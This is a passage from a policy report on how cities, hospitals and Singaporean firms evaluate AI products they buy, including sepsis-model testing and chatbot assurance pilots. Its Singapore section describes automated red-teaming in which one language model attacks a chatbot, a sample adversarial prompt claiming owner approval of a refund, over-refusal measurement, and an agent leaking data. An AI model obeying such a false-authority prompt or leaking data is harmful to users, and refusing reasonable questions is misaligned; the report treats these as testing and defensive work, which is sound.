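Evidence on contracts is thinner. Johnson and colleagues report that cities added the coalition's wording to their contract templates, but not how many vendors signed the new clauses. Some vendors refused to change their terms. Others cited intellectual property when they declined to complete FactSheets or answer questions in a formal tender. Cities also could not get accuracy figures broken down by demographic group.

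In the clearest refusal by a buyer, a vendor told an official (pseudonym Rebecca) that basic information about its model's performance was "proprietary". She turned the product down because her city's policy made that answer unacceptable and required an AI review before any purchase. Another city stopped paying for Zoom because staff were uncomfortable with its AI notetaker.

Neither case shows joint bargaining. Rebecca could refuse because her own city's policy gave her the authority, and the researchers do not trace that policy to a coalition template. In cities where reviewers lacked that authority, many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards. Staff also struggled to switch off AI features that vendors had added to software their city already depended on.

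These interviews took place in the coalition's first months, too early to judge what 900 agencies could achieve. But its members still buy separately, so a city that rejects an unhelpful vendor goes without the product, while the vendor can sell to the next city. An agreement among many members not to buy any product without seeing performance results would change this, though a member with an urgent need would be tempted to break it.

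### Purchases that skip the forms

Many AI systems reach a city without anyone using a template. All seven cities had purchasing rules, but staff could often buy cheap products with a city payment card, and free products needed no purchase. One city ran a generative AI pilot for $5. In another, an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its vendor.

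Some cities have closed part of this gap. One asks staff to tick a box in its purchasing software if a product involves AI, and the request then goes to a trained reviewer. Another requires staff to ask the IT department before using any AI system for work, whatever it costs, and keeps a list of tools they can use without asking again. Eslami and colleagues, who draw on the same interviews, recommend such reviews for free tools too. The template policy gives a city a reason to add these reviews, but somebody still has to change the purchasing software.

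### Are the copied policies used?

A city can copy a policy in an afternoon, so the policy may have no effect on daily work, a problem called decoupling. The Benton Institute's *AI in Local Government* summarises an analysis of published policies from 21 cities and counties. The policies drew on federal, state and other local guidance, and tended to address legal duties, risks such as bias, public transparency and human oversight. They may be similar because cities copied without thinking, or because cities sensibly chose wording that others had already worked out. The analysis covers what the cities wrote, which is the first level of uptake, and studies of documents cannot show whether the policies affect daily work.

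Selective adoption is slightly better evidence, because somebody had to read a template to choose from it. But a city might drop a clause because it does not apply or because it would be hard to carry out, and the interviews do not show which reason a city had.

There is some evidence of staffing and use, but not that the templates led to either. Three of the seven cities had set up AI reviews, run by IT staff. Employees in a few cities had evaluated systems themselves. In one, staff had to devise their own measures for a gunshot detector because the vendor provided neither results nor advice on testing it. More of the 19 employees thought monitoring was the vendor's job. WSFL's *Local governments expand AI use while navigating transparency concerns* reports that Lebanon, New Hampshire, publishes a list of every AI tool it uses, but does not say whether a template prompted this.

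San José was already overseeing its use of AI before it had a formal citywide AI policy. When the city compared its work with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, it had mandatory reviews of technology purchases, a working group on AI and a public register of algorithms. One of its conclusions was that it should write a policy. That policy would describe work that staff were already doing, whereas a town that downloads the template still has to set up the work it describes.

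The city rated itself from 1 to 4 on each of the framework's 72 items. It scored lowest on measurement, averaging 1.7, partly because many of those items concern developing models and the city buys most of its AI. It also found that it lacked thorough procedures for testing systems in use. Testing was a weak point even for this city, which went on to lead the coalition, so a town with one volunteer expert is unlikely to manage it with only a template.

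The seven cities in the interviews were mostly medium or large, and the researchers reached them through professional contacts. Employees in smaller cities were less likely to know about networks such as the coalition. After the interviews, the researchers sent staff educational material that answered their questions. They report that these conversations often led cities to join such networks or revise their purchasing, and sometimes to write new policies. This is the researchers' own impression of their influence, but it suggests a template may spread further when someone is available to explain it.

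Almost all the available figures measure adoption. The coalition publishes totals for members, agencies, contracts and FactSheets. It also says in its slides that members have written policies from the templates, but does not say how many. No published study appears to have followed a group of agencies to see whether copying a template changed their decisions.

A first check would be fairly easy because the coalition asks members to upload their adopted policies to a shared repository. A researcher could compare each policy with the template to see whether the blanks were filled in with real posts, then ask the people in those posts how many systems they reviewed last year and how many they rejected.

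## Hospitals that buy predictive models, and the network that lends them experts

Shared templates gave American cities better questions to ask vendors, but little help testing what they bought. US hospitals have the same problem. Researchers have measured how badly a widely sold product can perform in a hospital that did not develop it. Some large hospitals have begun lending experts to clinics that have none.

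A predictive model in a hospital estimates how likely a patient is to deteriorate, return after discharge or miss an appointment. Local evaluation means testing such a model on the hospital's own patients, in the setting where staff will use it. The best-studied example is a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Earlier research cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* associates each hour's delay in treatment with a 4% increase in mortality.

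### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the software in which many American hospitals keep their patients' records. In 2018 it released a model for predicting sepsis that runs inside that software. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and if the score passes a threshold, the software alerts staff. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an independent test of the Epic sepsis model. At a standard alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later study of two emergency departments in Houston, cites both figures as a reason for more hospitals to test the model.

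Suppose 70 of every 1,000 patients develop sepsis. The model catches 23 and misses 47. About 12% of its alerts are correct, so it flags about 190 patients, and nurses and doctors check nearly 170 people who do not have sepsis to find the 23 who do.

Epic's own results looked much better. A common measure of such models is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three outside studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals.

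*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) gives several possible reasons for the gap, including the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by predicting something the staff already knew. A hospital manager who saw only the vendor's figure could not have detected this.

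### The second version, at four health systems

Epic released a new version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and Epic can adjust it to each hospital's past patients before use. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all using adjusted versions. The new version did better than the old one at every site. At thresholds that caught 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of its alerts were correct, compared with 7% to 14% for the old version.

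The table shows these results as patients per 1,000. The share of cases caught is always 60% because the researchers chose each threshold to catch that share.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 41 | 64 | 35 | 18 |
| Cases caught | 25 | 38 | 21 | 11 |
| Cases missed | 16 | 26 | 14 | 7 |
| Patients flagged, roughly | 190 | 150 | 85 | 55 |
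| Score that triggers an alert | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |

The last row is the most useful for a hospital with no data scientist. To catch the same share of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory needed 37. Michigan would have missed more patients with Emory's threshold, and Emory's staff would have had more false alerts with Michigan's. Even with the vendor's adjustment, each hospital still had to choose a threshold by evaluating its own results.

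Even if a model tells patients apart equally well at two hospitals, its alerts will also be correct less often at the one where fewer patients have sepsis. In Oregon, the model did not flag 88% of patients without sepsis. If it performed equally well at a hospital where only 18 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, it would catch 11 of those 18 and wrongly flag 118 others. Only 8% of its alerts would be correct, instead of 26%, so staff would have much more reason to ignore them. MetroHealth has that rate of sepsis but got better results because the model did not flag 96% of unaffected patients there, which nobody could have known without testing it.

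The result also depends on whether the tester counts hospital stays or individual scores. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports results for the new version both ways. When each stay was counted once, the AUROC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were correct. When every score was counted separately (a four-day stay produces 384), the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. A nurse's experience of the alerts would probably be closer to the second set of figures.

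By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study and nearly three years after the new one came out. Some may have tested the old version and found it worked well enough. Others may lack the staff to set up the new one, since adjusting it requires usable historical data.

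### What a hospital needs to run the test

The study by Wong and colleagues gives a good idea of the work involved. The first two columns of the table follow their methods, and the third lists the people a hospital would probably need.

| What the test needs | Purpose | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Every score, with its time | To find who would have set off an alert, and when | IT staff who can extract records |
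| Cultures, antibiotic doses and measures of organ function | To establish who had sepsis and when it began | IT staff, and a clinician who knows the definition |
| The time of the first order for antibiotics or tests | To see whether the alert came before staff had noticed | The same people |
| Age, sex, race and ethnicity | To compare accuracy between groups | An analyst |
| A threshold, and a rule for repeated alerts | To limit false alerts to a number that staff can handle | Clinicians, and a manager with authority |

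The second row is the hardest, because patient records do not reliably show whether someone had sepsis. The researchers counted a patient as septic if staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics within set times, and the patient's organ function had also worsened by a set amount. Another definition would change which patients counted as septic, and therefore the accuracy figure.

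The four health systems collected data for 2 to 17 months, and the analysis took about four weeks. This was a research project with 16 authors, so a hospital that only wanted to choose a threshold could do less work. Free software, including a program from Epic, can do the calculations, but somebody still has to prepare the data and interpret the output, as with the fairness toolkits.

Even with skilled staff, a small hospital may have too few sepsis cases to measure precisely how many a model catches. Suppose a hospital treats 2,000 patients a year, 36 of them with sepsis, and the model catches 22. That is 61%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 77%. Michigan's estimate was 57% to 62%. The small hospital could combine its data with those of similar hospitals, or wait several years for more cases, though Epic might have changed the model by then.

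An accurate model can still fail to help patients. *Eliminating the AI digital divide by building local capacity* (Gulamali, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which a sepsis tool reduced deaths in one setting and had no effect in another. Whether a tool helps depends heavily on who receives the alert and what they do next, so a full local evaluation would continue after the hospital starts using the model.

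### Which hospitals say they test

In the American Hospital Association's annual survey of hospital information technology, about two thirds of hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Gulamali and colleagues cite an analysis by Paige Nong and colleagues (2025), in which 61% of hospitals had tested most or all of their models locally for accuracy and 44% had tested them for bias.

The 2024 survey shows an improvement. Of the hospitals that used predictive models, 71% had evaluated most or all of them for accuracy and 57% for bias. The averages conceal large differences between kinds of hospital:

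| Kind of hospital, 2024 | Uses predictive models | Tested for accuracy* | Tested for bias* | Monitors results after launch* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
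| Uses the leading records vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses another records vendor | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

*\* most or all of its models, as a share of hospitals that use any.*

Among hospitals that use predictive models, the gap in accuracy testing between members of larger systems and independent hospitals is 35 percentage points, compared with 9 points between the largest and smallest hospitals. The likely reason is that a small hospital in a system can call on the system's analysts. It is therefore already a spoke in a kind of hub-and-spoke network, in which expert organisations (the hubs) support less equipped ones (the spokes).

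The gap also grew between 2023 and 2024. Accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% among system members. Among independents it went from 44% to 41%, a change that could be due to chance.

Hospitals reported these figures themselves, typically through the chief information officer, and about half responded. Among those that used models, 15% did not know how many they had tested for accuracy, and 21% did not know how many they had tested for bias. The survey question covered evaluation with data "from your hospital or health system", so a rural hospital could answer "all models" because a city hospital in the same system had run the tests. The different thresholds at the four health systems show why testing at another hospital may not be enough. At best, the survey measures whether hospitals evaluated their models, which is the second level of uptake. It does not measure how well they did so, or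 whether any hospital rejected a model because of the result.

Hospitals were also more likely to test tools that predict inpatients' risks than administrative tools for outpatients. Nong and colleagues suggest that hospitals may underestimate the risk of the administrative tools. For example, if a clinic double-books patients whom a model expects to miss appointments, those patients will wait longer, and they may well be the people with the least reliable transport. Administrative uses are growing fastest. Among hospitals that use predictive models, the share using them for billing rose from 36% to 61% between 2023 and 2024, and the share using them for scheduling rose from 51% to 67%.

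### The Health AI Partnership's guides and practice network

In April 2022 Duke Health, the Mayo Clinic, the University of California at Berkeley and the law firm DLA Piper launched the Health AI Partnership with ten healthcare organisations. Its researchers analysed nearly 90 interviews and identified eight key decisions an organisation faces when it adopts an AI tool, from buying it to monitoring it in use. In May 2023 the partnership published guides to all eight, and later matched them to NIST's framework and other standards, according to Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Empowering Healthcare with Responsible AI*.

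The partnership's own members found some of this work difficult. In February 2023, 77 people met to discuss how a hospital can tell whether an AI tool will worsen health inequities. The organisers kept out regulators, journalists and software vendors so participants could talk frankly about their own models. Even after the earlier interviews, which had included specialists in AI ethics and bias, they had no agreed approach. The workshop contributed to a detailed framework for assessing a tool's effect on inequities, but Sendak, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Empowering US healthcare delivery organizations*, admit that the staff and data it requires "could be beyond reach" for most healthcare organisations.

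If most organisations cannot follow the partnership's guide, a shorter one will not help much, because they will still lack the data and the analyst. In 2024 the partnership therefore started a practice network that lends expertise to five sites. Medicine already had precedents for this. For instance, specialists at stroke centres advise rural hospitals remotely, and Project ECHO supports the treatment of chronic diseases in rural areas and prisons.

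The five sites are a community hospital in North Carolina and four community health centres, in California, Arizona, Texas and Minnesota. Community health centres are clinics that receive federal money to treat people in underserved areas, including many who cannot pay. Each site chose its own project:

- two chose an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinician's notes
- two chose products from the vendor of their records software
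- one chose a medical device with AI that the federal regulator had approved

The programme lasts 12 months and takes sites through the eight decisions. All sites attend monthly sessions on good practice. They can also bring questions to office hours with the Mayo Clinic and DLA Piper, and they meet regularly with mentors from Kaiser Permanente, a large health system.

The experts mostly give advice, so each site must do much of the work itself. Gulamali and colleagues recommend that a site have a project manager, IT staff, analysts, a clinician who champions the project and a senior executive who can secure funding. People from a hub may fill some of these roles. The recommendation fits Cohen and Levinthal's view that outside experts can only partly replace knowledgeable staff.

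The Center for Care Innovations, a non-profit that runs webinars with the partnership, passes on the more reassuring message that most organisations do not need a dedicated AI team and can train the staff who already handle IT, compliance and security. This advice is sensible for clinics that have such staff.

### A clinic in Arizona

North Country HealthCare runs 13 small clinics across northern Arizona, many of them near the Navajo Nation. Fierce Healthcare's *‘I wish we could be more optimistic’* covers its progress through the programme until shortly before its pilot began.

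North Country first had to decide whether to have an official AI tool. Many of its clinicians were already using free products, including ChatGPT and a scribe called Freed AI, and learning from online tutorials. Jennifer Cortes, a doctor there, concluded that they would continue and that the organisation needed "some guardrails". She also hoped that a scribe would reduce paperwork and so make it easier to keep staff in remote places. She found the partnership through its free webinars, and one of its leaders encouraged her to apply.

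North Country then decided to test a scribe at one site before using it elsewhere, and planned to survey patients and clinicians beforehand. Surveys can show whether people like the scribe and feel less tired. They are a poor way to find errors in the notes, such as a wrong dose, because clinicians would have corrected any they noticed and could not report the rest. A better check would be to compare a sample of drafts with recordings of the consultations and count what the scribe left out or invented. This would take a clinician's time but require no statistics beyond counting.

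The third decision was to set good rules for managing data in general, such as who may see what, before adding rules on AI. Staff realised they had no such rules as they went through the partnership's guidance on governing AI. This is the clearest known case among the five sites of the programme's content changing what an organisation did. The change was probably worth making even if the scribe proved useless.

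Most of the obstacles had nothing to do with AI. The clinics had trouble connecting to the internet almost every day. The vendor of their records software announced it would stop supporting their version in North America, and Cortes expected the move to a new system to take a year. Both the chief information officer and the compliance director left after the programme began. A clinic that followed the advice to train existing staff would have trained both of them. The organisation was also short of money and feared cuts to Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, which provides almost half its revenue.

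The outside experts partly made up for the missing staff, though their office hours could not fix the internet connection. Cortes was grateful that the network would review some of the clinic's work, but still wished for "at least" a compliance person.

Health AI Partnership's *The Little Clinic That Could*, an announcement for a later webinar, names the pilot site as the clinic in Kingman and describes how the organisation built its AI governance "from scratch". It presents the story as an example of success for small organisations, which may be fair, but it gives no results from the pilot. The published details concern rules and preparation, and do not show whether the scribe's notes were accurate or whether the clinic would have stopped using the scribe if they were not.

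### No results yet

The partnership arranged an independent evaluation of the practice network, a step not taken for most of the guides and templates for small organisations. The findings were not available when Gulamali and colleagues published their paper in October 2025, and none appear to have come out since. The evaluation will cover only five sites, with different products and no apparent comparison group. It may explain what kind of help was useful, but it will probably not show what would have happened without any.

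Five sites are also very few in a country with roughly 1,500 community health centres and 6,200 hospitals. At five a year, reaching them all would take more than 1,500 years. The partnership plans for organisations to become hubs themselves once they have learned enough, and for federal or state governments to fund regional centres to coordinate the work.

Employees of Epic, DLA Piper and Manatt Health helped write the paper and have an interest in this plan, which proposes that vendors and professional service firms act as hubs and receive funding for the help they give. Such firms have relevant knowledge, but a clinic that asks a vendor to help test the vendor's own product would need someone else to check the answer.

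### The precedent of the Regional Extension Centers

Gulamali and colleagues base much of their case on an earlier programme. In 2009 Congress passed a law to pay doctors and hospitals that adopted electronic health records. Small and rural hospitals still lagged behind, and from 2010 the federal government funded Regional Extension Centers, which helped smaller practices choose a vendor, trained their staff and advised them on privacy and security. By 2014, 89% of the centres' participants had adopted all or part of an electronic records system, compared with 58% of non-participants. Gulamali and colleagues conclude that payments alone were not enough and that practical help was essential.

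The difference of 31 percentage points does not establish this, because practices chose whether to take part. The Cyber Essentials insurance figures have the same weakness. Practices that already planned to buy electronic records had a good reason to sign up for free help, unlike those that had decided to keep their paper files.

The raw comparison could also understate the benefit if most participants were practices that found adoption hardest, which the centres existed to help. A fairer comparison would match practices of similar size, location and earlier plans, or use places where a centre opened late. Without that, the figures are consistent with a large effect but do not establish its size.

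The evidence from telehealth, the paper's other precedent, is weaker. Federally funded resource centres supported the growth of telehealth, and the share of physicians whose practices offered remote appointments rose from 25% in 2018 to 74% in 2022. But the pandemic began in the middle of that period, and Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people, broadened its coverage of remote appointments. Most practices would have had to offer remote appointments even without the centres.

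Both sets of figures also measure adoption, which is a poor guide to whether people use AI safely. A practice that installs electronic records has mostly achieved what the programme wanted, but a hospital that installs a sepsis model may have achieved nothing, or made matters worse by overwhelming its nurses with false alerts. Gulamali and colleagues recognise this and say that evaluations of AI programmes should measure safe and effective use, and that a good programme would also lead organisations to drop tools that do not work. By that standard, a hub that persuaded a clinic not to buy a scribe could count as a success, though it would count as a failure in adoption figures.

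Electronic records also helped to create the present problem by giving vendors a way to put predictive models into hundreds of hospitals at once. An organisation can now switch on a model much more easily than it can test one. In the 2024 survey, 80% of the hospitals that used predictive models had got some from their records vendor.

### The Coalition for Health AI and existing networks

The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a membership organisation of health systems, technology companies and others, writes guidance on AI in medicine. It is trying to reach more clinics through organisations they already belong to, and has partnered with the National Association of Community Health Centers. Healthcare Dive reports that the two plan a curriculum on AI for health centres' clinicians and leaders, a certification for vendors that want to sell to the centres, and research on how AI affects the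 centres' patients.

The hubs would be primary care associations, which support the health centres in a state, and networks through which centres share technology. CHAI would vet vendors that could, for example, monitor AI systems for a clinic, according to Fierce Healthcare. The hub arrangement should be easier to expand than a programme that selects five sites by competition, because the associations already know their members. If the centres shared technology, an association could also combine their data, which would help with the problem of too few cases.

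In an interview on CHAI's website, an Iowa primary care association with 14 health centres said that its members "didn't know where to start with AI". The association, which belongs to CHAI, could not keep up with every new rule and product, so it passed on CHAI's materials. The interview does not cover what the health centres did with them.

A vendor certification could save clinics a lot of work. A certifier can check that a vendor has tested its product and described it honestly, but it can't determine which alert threshold suits a particular clinic's patients. CHAI's members include companies that sell AI, so a clinic would want to know who sets the certification's standards and how many vendors have failed to meet them.

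Larger organisations want this kind of help too. In September 2025, researchers in Minnesota met ten leaders from six health systems, who said that vendors often gave them too little information to make a decision. Some already used CHAI's model cards. The leaders asked for practical guidelines, staff education, ways to get more information from vendors, and dashboards showing how well a model was working, according to an abstract in *2025 Advances in Learning Health System Sciences (AiLHSS) Conference* (2026).

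### Capacity before compliance

Gulamali and colleagues want governments to help organisations test AI before requiring them to do so. They argue that if a regulator required local evaluation now, a large academic hospital would comply, but a rural clinic could not run the test and would have to give up AI. The clinic's patients would lose whatever benefit the tools bring, and the rule would widen the gap between rich and poor hospitals that it was partly meant to close. The rule could instead lead to decoupling, where clinics that cannot test a model write a document saying that they have.

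The obvious reply is that patients are exposed in the meantime, because many clinics without experts already use models they haven't tested. The argument depends on such clinics having to choose between tested AI and no AI. Multiplying the 2024 survey's figures suggests that roughly 22% of all independent hospitals used predictive models and did not report testing most of them for accuracy. The figure was almost the same, at 21%, for hospitals in larger systems, which were much more likely to use models but also more likely to report testing them. So the rule would also affect many well-equipped hospitals, which have less excuse for not testing.

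How much harm a delay does depends on whether an untested model does more good than harm on average. A hospital that had to switch off the first Epic model would have lost a tool that missed two thirds of cases and was usually wrong when it raised an alert. Losing the second version at MetroHealth would have been considerably worse. Nobody can tell which situation a hospital is in until someone tests its model, which is the best argument for paying for tests soon, whichever side is right about regulation.

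A regulator could impose some duties immediately. A clinic with no analyst can still keep a list of its models, name a person responsible for each, and ask the vendor whether any of them are outdated. The regulator could postpone the duty to test until the clinic has access to a hub or a paid outside tester, of the kind that Singapore has matched with companies. Part of the duty could also fall on vendors. Epic, for instance, could refuse to switch on alerts until a hospital has looked at its own results and chosen a threshold.

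Healthcare organisations already have some legal duties of this kind. Sendak and colleagues note that a federal rule of April 2024 makes these organisations liable for discrimination that results from their use of AI. A rural clinic is therefore responsible for bias that it probably cannot measure. This supports the case for help, but it also shows that the choice between help and rules is partly theoretical, because some rules already apply.

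The history of electronic records is not clear evidence for putting help first. The extension centres opened in 2010 to help practices reach "meaningful use" of the records, and payments for meeting that standard began in 2011. Practices therefore got help and a reason to use it at almost the same time, and fewer might have asked for help without the payments. The five sites in the practice network competed for their places and had people like Cortes who pushed for the work, but a hospital that sees no problem with its sepsis alerts is unlikely to apply.

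## Singapore's pairing of AI users with outside testers

An organisation that can't borrow an expert may be able to hire one. In February 2025 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It matched organisations that used generative AI with companies that test it. The testers evaluated whole applications, such as a chatbot together with the documents it draws on. This was a form of local evaluation, which is useful because a thoroughly tested language model can still give wrong answers about a particular hospital or airport.

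### Who took part and who paid

AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) covers 17 deployers and 16 testing firms, from ten industries including banking, healthcare and technology. About half were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. Twelve of the AI applications were for the deployer's own staff and five were for outside users. Two applications had two testers each, and one testing firm only gave advice.

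Few of the participants resembled a small business such as a letting agency; they included a multinational bank, a drug company and Changi Airport. Five of the 17 "deployers" intended their application for business clients, which makes them closer to vendors. All the participants volunteered, so they were probably more willing than most to let someone look for faults.

The main report does not list the testers' fees. The rules of the follow-on programme, AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), mention testers who had previously worked for free, so at least some deployers probably paid nothing. The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so their account explains how the tests were designed but seldom whether an application passed.

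### A hospital's colonoscopy summaries

Changi General Hospital had built an application that summarises reports on colonoscopies and the tissue removed during them. It extracts eight facts, such as the number of polyps, and uses American guidelines to recommend when the patient should return. The hospital hoped eventually to use it without a person checking every summary. It had been scoring the summaries with a standard open-source metric, but was unsure whether the scores matched a doctor's judgement.

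Such a metric may give every fact equal weight. A summary that got seven of eight facts right would score 88%, even if the error was in the number of polyps and led the patient to come back years too late.

The tester, a consulting company called SoftServe, used about 100 anonymised past reports for which the hospital and its medical experts had prepared correct answers. It compared each extracted fact, and then the recommendation, with those answers. It also wrote the guidelines as a computer program to check whether each recommendation followed from the extracted facts. The work took the two teams about 30 hours.

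The scores are confidential, but AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) reports that the application sometimes made the right recommendation from wrong facts. Suppose a patient should return in three years if they have at least five polyps or one of at least 10 mm. If the application miscounts the polyps but measures a large one correctly, its recommendation is still right. Testing only the recommendations would miss this error, which could lead to a wrong recommendation for a patient with six small polyps.

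The case study also suggests that extracting one fact at a time was much more accurate than extracting all eight at once, but the comparison was unfair because the facts extracted one at a time were used as the reference answers.

The hospital rewrote its prompt so that the application listed the facts in a fixed format, which made the test possible. The case study recommends having the application quote the passage behind each fact and send uncertain cases to a person, but does not report whether the hospital made these changes. According to the case study, 100 reports cannot cover the variety of real ones. Even if the application had made no mistakes in 100 reports, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%.

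### An airport's chatbot

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. The airport was mainly concerned about users' safety, public trust and its own reputation. It worked with the testing firm PRISM Eval to define six kinds of harmful content based on these concerns, including misinformation, hate and illegal activities.

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) describes how PRISM Eval's software used one language model to attack another. The software sent AskMax a prompt, scored how unsafe or misleading the reply was, then rewrote the prompt and tried again. This produced thousands of attacks, many of which a person would have struggled to think of.

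A second firm, Guardrails AI, simulated ordinary travellers. Airport staff helped define types of user, and a language model wrote large numbers of questions that such users might ask. Guardrails AI looked for invented facts, toxic replies and refusals to answer reasonable questions. Refusals matter because a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score on a test for harmful content. The airport measured the false refusal rate, which is the share of refused requests that AskMax should have answered. If AskMax refused 40 questions and its documents covered 10 of them, the rate would be 25%.

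IMDA's account does not give the share of attacks that succeeded or mention any change to AskMax.

### Language models as judges

Few experts have time to score thousands of answers, so testers often use a second language model as a judge. It receives the question, the answer and instructions such as "fail the answer if the airport's documents do not support it", and returns a score. Testers did this for 13 or 14 of the pilot's 17 applications (the main report gives both numbers).

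A judge can make the same mistakes as the model it assesses. IMDA warns that judges may also give longer answers higher scores or score the same answer differently on different runs. Vague instructions also cause errors. "Faithful to the source", for example, can mean that the source supports the answer or only that it does not contradict it. If AskMax says a lounge has showers and the airport's documents don't mention them, the answer passes only under the second meaning.

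Testers can check a judge by having experts rate a sample of the same answers, but the overall rate of agreement can be misleading. Suppose experts find 10 wrong answers in a sample of 100:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Good answers rejected | 0 of 90 | 12 of 90 |
| Agreement with the experts | 90% | 86% |

Judge A agrees with the experts more often but is useless because it passes everything. A tester should therefore report the first two rows as well as the third. In the main report, Shahul E.S. of the testing company Ragas recommends that experts also write down their reasons, which the tester can use to improve the judge's instructions.

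At the hospital, SoftServe avoided the problem by checking facts with ordinary code. This works well for a fact such as the number of polyps, but code cannot easily detect an offensive reply.

### Deciding what to test, and finding the data

Martin Saerbeck of the testing firm Aiquris called running tests "the easy part". Participants found it harder to decide which tests to run and what the results meant. Published lists of AI risks are long. Most organisations had not automated similar work before, so they had little experience of what a bad result looked like. A good answer is also hard to define when the output is free text.

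Some pairs started from a long list of risks and ranked them. Others, including the airport and its testers, started from what worried the organisation, which was quicker but could be harder to justify to a regulator. The pairs chose widely different risks. Fourtitude, which makes a chatbot for Malaysian public services, worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. MIND Interview, which makes a tool for screening job candidates, tested for bias using impact ratios, as auditors do under New York City's law.

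Suitable test data were scarce for 13 of the 17. The hospital had old reports, but experts had to label them first. Privacy and confidentiality rules kept some testers from seeing relevant data. For a road safety chatbot, the testing firm Verify AI had a language model write questions from the document the chatbot used. This takes little effort, but the document answers every such question, so the test would not show how the chatbot responds to questions the document doesn't cover.

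Most testers ended up using a few hundred test cases because planning took up much of the time. The main report also found that organisations underestimated how much work their own experts would have to do, from choosing risks to interpreting results.

### The starter kit

IMDA turned these lessons into a voluntary guide. A May 2025 draft covered four risks, according to PR Newswire's *Singapore Unveils Insights from World's First Technical Testing of Real World Applications* (2025). Version 1.0, from January 2026, added bias in decisions as a risk and drew on feedback from more than 60 companies. It is over 100 pages long and is mainly for developers, testers and compliance staff.

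Unlike NIST's framework and the short government guides, the starter kit specifies how many test questions to use: at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. It explains how to choose a pass mark but does not set a universal one. A firm should choose its mark before testing, so that nobody is tempted to lower it after a bad result. The firm could require the application to do at least as well as the person who did the job before, and allow no failures on the most dangerous subjects.

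The bicycle-parts firm could use some of the kit without hiring anyone. This table gives examples of tests it might use to cover the five risks.

| Risk in the starter kit | A test for the firm's chatbot |
|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Ask 50 real questions about refunds and compare the answers with the firm's terms |
| Bias in decisions | Ask the same questions in imperfect English, if the chatbot decides who gets a refund |
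| Undesirable content | Send rude messages and see how it replies |
| Data leakage | Ask for another customer's address |
| Adversarial prompts | Tell it that the owner has approved a full refund |

A test of fifty questions can reveal a common fault, but it is too small to show that the error rate is low. If the chatbot gets two wrong, it scores 96%, but its true error rate could plausibly be from under 1% to about 14%.

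The AI Verify Foundation also offers Moonshot, a free program that runs some of the tests. The foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* gives an example in which the user connects the application, supplies an access key, chooses a judge model and receives a grade from A to E. The owner of the bicycle-parts firm may be unable to connect Moonshot to a chatbot she rents, and would then have to type in the questions herself. The grade is easy to read, but an A means little if the test questions differ from those her customers ask.

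In October 2026 IMDA released a separate kit for AI agents. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the kit has testers check whether an agent reached the right outcome, and also which tools it used, what information it accessed and whether it kept within its permissions. Such a test could reveal that the letting agency's email assistant had replied politely to a tenant but had also sent the tenant's bank details to a stranger.

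### Later rounds, and what the tester leaves behind

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total appears to include the pilot's 17, since the latest round had 13. These included an accounting application with AI agents, a legal research tool and a chatbot that gives children emotional support. Test results are still confidential under the programme's rules.

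Three deployers from the pilot came back, each with a different tester. Changi General Hospital replaced SoftServe with Guardrails AI, which tested a different application, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment and doses. Dynamo AI tested a customer support chatbot for Fourtitude. NCS, which had entered a coding assistant in the pilot, had Aiquris test a career guidance assistant. All three deployers presumably found the first test worthwhile. The hospital may have returned because it had learned to value testing or because it still could not test alone.

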